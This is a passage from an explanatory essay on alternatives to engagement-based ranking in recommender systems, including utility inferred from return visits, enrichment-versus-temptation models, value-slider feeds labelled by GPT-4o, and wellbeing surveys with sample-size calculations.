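They tested the method on a simulated user whose visits followed the model. Ranking by estimated utility achieved the highest possible score, while ranking by a mixture of utility and moreishness, their stand-in for engagement, scored about half that when the two conflicted even slightly. The method needs a lot of data. One test used about a million sessions, which someone who opens an app ten times a day would take 280 years to produce. Fewer sessions might be enough for a rough estimate, and the researchers suggest pooling data from people who behave alike, though this would make the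 results somewhat less personalised.

A more basic problem is that habits can also last for weeks, as they did in the 2020 phone-use experiment, and this method will mistake such habits for utility. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model long-term addictive use. The method can also undervalue content that solves a problem for good, since someone who has learned to fix a tap has no reason to come back for more videos about taps.

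Short-term return data can't show whether people come back to an app on impulse or because it is useful. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that the median time before people returned was about 2.2 hours shorter after sessions of more than five minutes than after briefer ones. But heavy users probably have longer sessions and return sooner anyway, and in the two-speed model either motive could explain a return a few hours earlier.

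Agarwal and colleagues reply that their method should still guide platforms better than engagement does, and they cite earlier evidence that utility and long-term retention go together. That is a reasonable hope, but the choice of objective matters even if the estimates are perfect. A platform that maximises utility per session will show the most useful items, while one that maximises total utility over a year may prefer slightly less useful items that leave people wanting more, because they bring people back more often.

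### Temptation and the alternatives to watching

Recommending the most worthwhile item achieves nothing if the person then chooses something else. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025) recall that one of them ordered a DVD of *Lawrence of Arabia*, which is nearly four hours long, and returned it unwatched four months later. That person finally watched the film on a 15-hour flight, when there was little else to do.

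They give every item two qualities. Enrichment is whatever the user really wants from it, and temptation is its immediate appeal. A person picks the option with the highest choice score,

λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

where λ is the weight the person gives to enrichment when choosing. The options include something to do away from the platform. In the invented example below, λ is 0.25. The alternative is either gambling online, with an enrichment of −2 and a choice score of 4.75, or revising for an exam, with an enrichment of 9 and a choice score of 3.

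| Platform offers | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Enrichment gained if the alternative is gambling | Enrichment gained if the alternative is revising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 | −2 (gambles) | 8 |
| Popular science | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Cat videos | 2 | 9 | 7.25 | 2 | 2 |
| Nothing | | | | −2 (gambles) | 9 (revises) |

Popular science is the best offer to the gambler because it is tempting enough to compete with gambling. The student does best if the platform offers nothing. If the platform offered all three videos at once, both people would watch cats, so in this model a longer menu can do harm. Anwar and colleagues prove that a platform that fully knows a person's tastes and possible alternatives should always offer the item with the highest expected enrichment, even if it doesn't know which alternative is available that day. If gambling and revising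 were equally likely, that item would be popular science.

No platform has such knowledge, so the method estimates it from ratings, records of what people chose from each menu, and a short survey about how worthwhile people's other activities are. It assumes that people give enrichment more weight when they rate an item than when they choose one, so a film that people often pick but rate poorly is probably tempting. It also assumes that the appeal of other activities is unrelated to how enriching they are. That seems doubtful, because the most tempting activities, such as gambling, may also be among the least enriching.

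In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, the method beat every rival tested. Ranking by predicted clicks did better than ranking by ratings when the platform's items were on average more enriching than the alternatives, because it kept people away from something worse. Anwar and colleagues also used real film ratings from MovieLens, a movie recommendation site. MovieLens doesn't record which films people chose from a menu, so they simulated the choices, fitted their own model, and treated its estimates as the truth. The test therefore shows that the method works with realistic ratings if the model is right, but not whether people choose as the model assumes. They think the method suits YouTube or Netflix better than a feed of short posts, where people take in almost everything they see.

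Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, also allow a recommender to suggest nothing. Their system suggests an outing only if the chance that the person's enjoyment will outweigh the burden of getting there exceeds a threshold. If a restaurant across town offers an expected net gain of 1 with a standard deviation of 2, that chance is about 69%, assuming a normal distribution. A system with an 80% threshold would suggest somewhere closer or nothing. An alternative rule compares the outing with the best one the person could have found alone. They, too, tested their proposal on simulated people.

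A platform that withholds videos because a student ought to be revising may seem paternalistic, overriding her choices for her own good. Anwar and colleagues reply that any ranker has to serve either people's considered aims or their momentary desires, and that their system only helps users pursue goals they already have. They liken it to "libertarian paternalism", in which institutions steer people but leave them free to choose otherwise. They suggest letting users choose at the start between their system and engagement ranking, and predict that users would always choose their system.

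This is a good answer to anyone who thinks engagement ranking is neutral. It is a weaker defence of acting on the platform's estimates, because the student may be watching cat videos after finishing her revision. A choice at sign-up also gives priority to what users decide in advance, and Bernheim and Rangel deny that planning ahead automatically makes a choice more authoritative. Users would be better protected if they could see and correct the system's assumptions about them, and switch the system off at any time. Many would probably accept help on those terms, since many people in the phone-use experiment set limits on their own apps and kept them.

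This model and the one based on return visits also raise a privacy problem, since they produce estimates of what each person finds hard to resist. A company could use those estimates to keep people watching, so users would have to trust the company to discard them or use them only as promised.

### Feeds ranked by chosen values

A platform could let users state their aims instead of inferring them. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) rank posts by 19 basic values from psychology. The language model GPT-4o scores how strongly each post supports each value, from 0 to 6. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the weighted sum of a post's scores determines its rank.

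Suppose someone gives caring a weight of 1 and reputation a weight of −0.5. A post about neighbours raising money for a hospital might score 5 for caring and 0 for reputation, for a total of 5. A post by a celebrity boasting about a donation might score 4 for each, for a total of 2. The model's scores differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, slightly less than individual raters' scores did (1.07), so its labels are about as good as one person's ratings.

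In the first experiment, 141 American X users each compared pairs of 20-post feeds drawn from about 270 posts in their own "For You" feed. One feed kept X's order, while the other started with posts that expressed one of the participant's most important values. Participants correctly identified the feed ranked by that value in 76.1% of trials (chance was 50%). They recognised feeds ranked by protecting nature every time and feeds ranked by caring 90% of the time, but did no better than chance for a value about not upsetting other people. A second experiment gave 250 people sliders for all 19 values. The resulting feeds were almost uncorrelated with X's order (average rank correlation 0.06), but people found feeds that combined more values harder to recognise.

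The experiments therefore tested whether people can notice the effect of their settings. They don't show that anyone enjoyed the new feed more or felt better for using it. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that people may not want to see their own values reflected in their feeds. For example, someone who admires humility may still love watching a footballer celebrate.

User-controlled sliders largely avoid the charge of paternalism, though the researchers recognise that a platform or government could use the same method to impose values on everyone. People might also use sliders to shut out opposing political views. In the 2023 Twitter audit, a feed built from participants' stated preferences contained fewer posts from their political opponents. Sliders could have a similar effect even if none were explicitly political. For example, a user who raises tradition and lowers equality might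 lose many posts from one party.

People are entitled to avoid politics they dislike, so I would not treat every such loss as a fault.

To limit this, a platform could break ties between posts with similar scores in favour of the more civil one, as the researchers did in the audit. It could also tell users how much their settings have narrowed what they see.

### Wellbeing as a target or a limit

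The most direct proposal is to ask people over weeks or months how they feel and how their lives are going, and to judge the ranker by their answers. Stray and Hadfield described a step in this direction in 2023. With Meta employees and researchers from several universities, they had spent two years on an experiment to make Facebook's ranking respond to volunteers' feedback over several months.

Survey answers about a whole month are hard to use as training labels. Someone who reports a bad month has seen thousands of posts, and the answer doesn't show which of them mattered, if any did. Such answers are better suited to comparing rankers, so they are a possible launch metric. A company could use them as a target, by choosing the ranker whose users report the highest wellbeing, or as a limit, by choosing the most engaging ranker that doesn't reduce wellbeing.

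| Invented ranker | Change in time spent | Change in wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| A | +3% | −0.02 SD |
| B | +1% | 0 |
| C | −4% | +0.03 SD |

A company that considers only engagement picks option A, one with a wellbeing limit picks B, and one with a wellbeing target picks C. The limit costs the company less than the target does, but it never requires wellbeing to improve.

Either approach needs a very large survey, because the effects are likely to be small. Giving up Facebook altogether improved mood by only 0.06 SD, so a better ranker might plausibly achieve half of that or less. For a test with two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is about

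n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where d is the true difference in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

| True difference | Answers needed in each group | People to survey in each group if 5% answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 SD | 1,570 | 31,400 |
| 0.03 SD | 17,400 | 349,000 |
| 0.01 SD | 157,000 | 3.1 million |

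Surveying the same people before and after reduces the number of participants needed, by about half if the two answers correlate at 0.7. Even so, outside researchers can rarely recruit this many people, though a large platform can. Without the earlier answers, detecting an effect of 0.01 SD at $10 per participant would cost about $3.1 million in payments alone. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, with more than 9,000 participants, could reliably detect only wellbeing effects of about 0.05 SD or more.

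If a limit only forbids statistically significant falls in wellbeing, almost any change will pass when the survey is small. The company should instead have to show that any fall is smaller than an agreed amount. Small harms can also add up. Twenty changes that each lower wellbeing by 0.005 SD would be very hard to detect individually, but together they would lower it by 0.1 SD. Detecting that total would take only 1,570 answers in each group, provided the company had kept a holdback group that received none of the changes.

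When managers' bonuses depend on a wellbeing survey, they have a reason to raise the scores without improving wellbeing. A team could ask the questions on Friday evenings or after a funny clip. A ranker trained on the answers might learn to place the questions after funny clips even if nobody intended it. It would help to time the survey randomly, have an independent body run it, and include some questions that the company never uses for training. These precautions are easier to take with a survey that only compares groups than with one that shapes every user's feed.

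Comparing two rankers requires less private information than protecting people at particular risk. For the comparison, a company needs only the average answers of two groups, and an outside body could collect them without telling the company how each person answered. To protect people at particular risk, the company would need to know who they are. A list of users who are probably depressed or have an eating disorder would be dangerous if it leaked or reached advertisers, so the company would need strong reasons and explicit consent to make one.

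Lost revenue may be the largest practical obstacle. Demoting low-quality or toxic posts has sometimes increased use, so a loss isn't inevitable. But if self-control problems account for nearly a third of phone use, as Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimate, an objective that removed even part of this use would greatly reduce viewing time for an advertising business, and better retention might not make up for it. A subscription service has less to lose because its income doesn't rise with every extra minute. Companies that rely on advertising are more likely to accept a limit than a target, and a regulator may have to require either one.

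The table compares what the proposals target, what data they need, and how researchers have tested them.

| Proposal | Quantity targeted | Data needed | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden value with an anchor | A judgement of each item, which the anchor defines | Behaviour logs, one trusted button, random and ranked samples | Three days of Twitter notifications, checked for plausible results |
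| Timing of return visits | Reflective judgement, inferred from lasting effects on visits | Visit times and the content of each session | One simulated user at a time |
| Enrichment and temptation | What the user wants on reflection | Ratings, choices from menus, a survey about alternatives | Simulations, some based on real film ratings |
| Silence unless a benefit is likely | Felt benefit minus the cost of travel | Preferences, travel times and costs | Simulated travellers |
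| Chosen values | The values a user wants the feed to express | Questionnaire or sliders, and labels from a language model | Recognition tests with 141 and 250 people |
| Direct measurement | Mood or life satisfaction | Repeated surveys of large random groups | Used to evaluate rankers, with average effects near zero |
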